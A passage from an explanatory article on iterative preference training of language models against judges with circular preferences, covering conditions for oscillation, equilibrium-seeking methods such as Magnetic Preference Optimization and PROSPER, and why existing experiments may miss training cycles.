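Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting point, for any set of preferences. The sum of α and a term proportional to both βλ and the strength of the preferences must be below 1. This is much stricter than the condition for small swings to die out. For the three-answer circle with α = 0.8, the guarantee applies only when aβλ is below about 0.23, whereas small swings die out up to about 1.04.

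Their main experiments used real preference data but didn't retrain a language model. They took responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people score model responses on several qualities, and built preferences among four responses at a time. For each pair, they chose one quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a win probability. After filtering, this left 118 circular cases and 4,924 strongly consistent ones. They then applied the formula for 3,000 rounds.

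In the circular cases, oscillation became stronger on average as α or βλ rose, though some cases needed much larger values than others. The proof covers only a symmetrical circle of three, so these cases are evidence that less regular circles can also cause oscillation. They don't show how common such circles are, because choosing a random quality for each pair helped create them.

### Making the latest model settle

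A different target for the loop is a Nash equilibrium from game theory, which here is a mix of answers that wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. In the three-answer circle, the mix is one third of each answer. Such a mix exists even when no single answer beats all the others.

The average over all rounds can approach this equilibrium while the latest model keeps circling. In the worked example, the model in round 16 produces A 90% of the time, but the average over rounds 0 to 16 is 39% A, 35% B and 26% C. Using the average would mean keeping every past model, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) says requires too much storage and computation for language models, and developers normally want to release the latest model.

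*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes the latest model converge by adding a second anchor, called the magnet. One penalty limits how far the model moves in each step, and another pulls it towards the magnet, which stays still for many steps. With a small enough step, the model settles at a compromise between the equilibrium and the magnet. The magnet then moves to that compromise, and the process repeats. Wang and colleagues prove that each move brings the magnet closer to the equilibrium.

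The version for language models makes a simplification that seems to weaken this guarantee. As described, it keeps both the opponent and the magnet fixed between updates, then replaces both with the current model. If training reached its optimum each time, this would be the loop with α = λ = 1 again, which doesn't settle when the judge's preferences are circular.

The method still improved the models. Over three rounds with Gemma 2B, the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the starting model's rose from 51.8% to 69.9% and then 79.5%. A separate safety model also rated each round's answers as less harmful than the previous round's. With Llama 3 8B, the average score on six general benchmarks rose only from 33.2 to 33.9 over four rounds. The Gemma experiment used safety because it is a single, well-defined quality, so few of the preferences may have run in circles. An ordinary consistent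 reward would also produce steady improvement.

Another remedy is to use "optimistic" updates, which anticipate the next round by adding to each answer's margin the amount it changed since the previous round. With βa = 0.5 in the three-answer example, small swings then shrink by about 5% a round instead of growing by 4%. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that the latest model converges to the original equilibrium with such updates if some equilibrium includes every answer.

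### Keeping the criteria separate

Zhang and colleagues tried to address circular preferences before the judge combines its criteria. They tested Qwen3 14B on 100 prompts, each with a checklist of requirements. Judging one requirement at a time produced fewer circles than judging the whole checklist at once, but some remained.

Their method, PROSPER, therefore looks for a model that does as well as possible on its worst criterion against a strong opponent. They call such a model a maximum entropy Blackwell winner, after the mathematician David Blackwell. For each prompt, PROSPER finds the criterion on which the current model does worst and trains on that one. A KL penalty keeps the imagined opponent close to a reference model. Without this penalty, an opponent in the example of the three drafts could always submit the best draft for the criterion in use, and even an equal mix would win only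 one comparison in six, counting each tie as half a win.

| Qwen2.5 7B | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum of checklist scores | 42.5 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with separate criteria | 49.2 | 37.6 |

Separate criteria helped on Arena-Hard but made little difference on AlpacaEval, where most of the gain came from other parts of the method. The theory guarantees that at least one round produces a model close to the target, but that round may not be the last, so the guarantee doesn't rule out circling.

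In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a circular part. Training starts with the ranking and gradually adds the circular part. Their best model reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval, higher than versions whose preference model didn't separate the two.

### Oscillation in actual training

None of these studies reports a language model that oscillated during training. They derive the oscillation mathematically or simulate it with small sets of answers, and their experiments on language models measure whether the answers improve. Circular preferences are well documented, but their effect on a real training loop is still mostly a prediction.

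Scores do sometimes fall and recover. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), the method XPO scored lower on two versions of AlpacaEval in the second round and recovered in the third. Another method, INPO, fell from 52.4 to 50.8 on Arena-Hard between rounds two and three. Noise or over-optimisation could produce the same pattern, and neither result shows the model returning to its earlier answers.

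Existing experiments could easily miss a cycle. Most last three or four rounds, while the worked example took 13 to return to its first leader. Cycles also occur on particular prompts, so averaging over many prompts can hide them. Xu and colleagues found circular verdicts on individual instructions, but no circle among 20 models once they averaged over all the instructions. A model in training could likewise keep changing its answers to some prompts while its average score stayed level.

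A direct test would run the loop for at least 20 rounds on prompts where the judge's preferences are known to run in a circle, and track how often the model gives each type of answer. The frozen judge could then compare models from different rounds. If it preferred the round 10 model to round 5, round 15 to round 10, and round 5 to round 15, the training would have reproduced the judge's circle.
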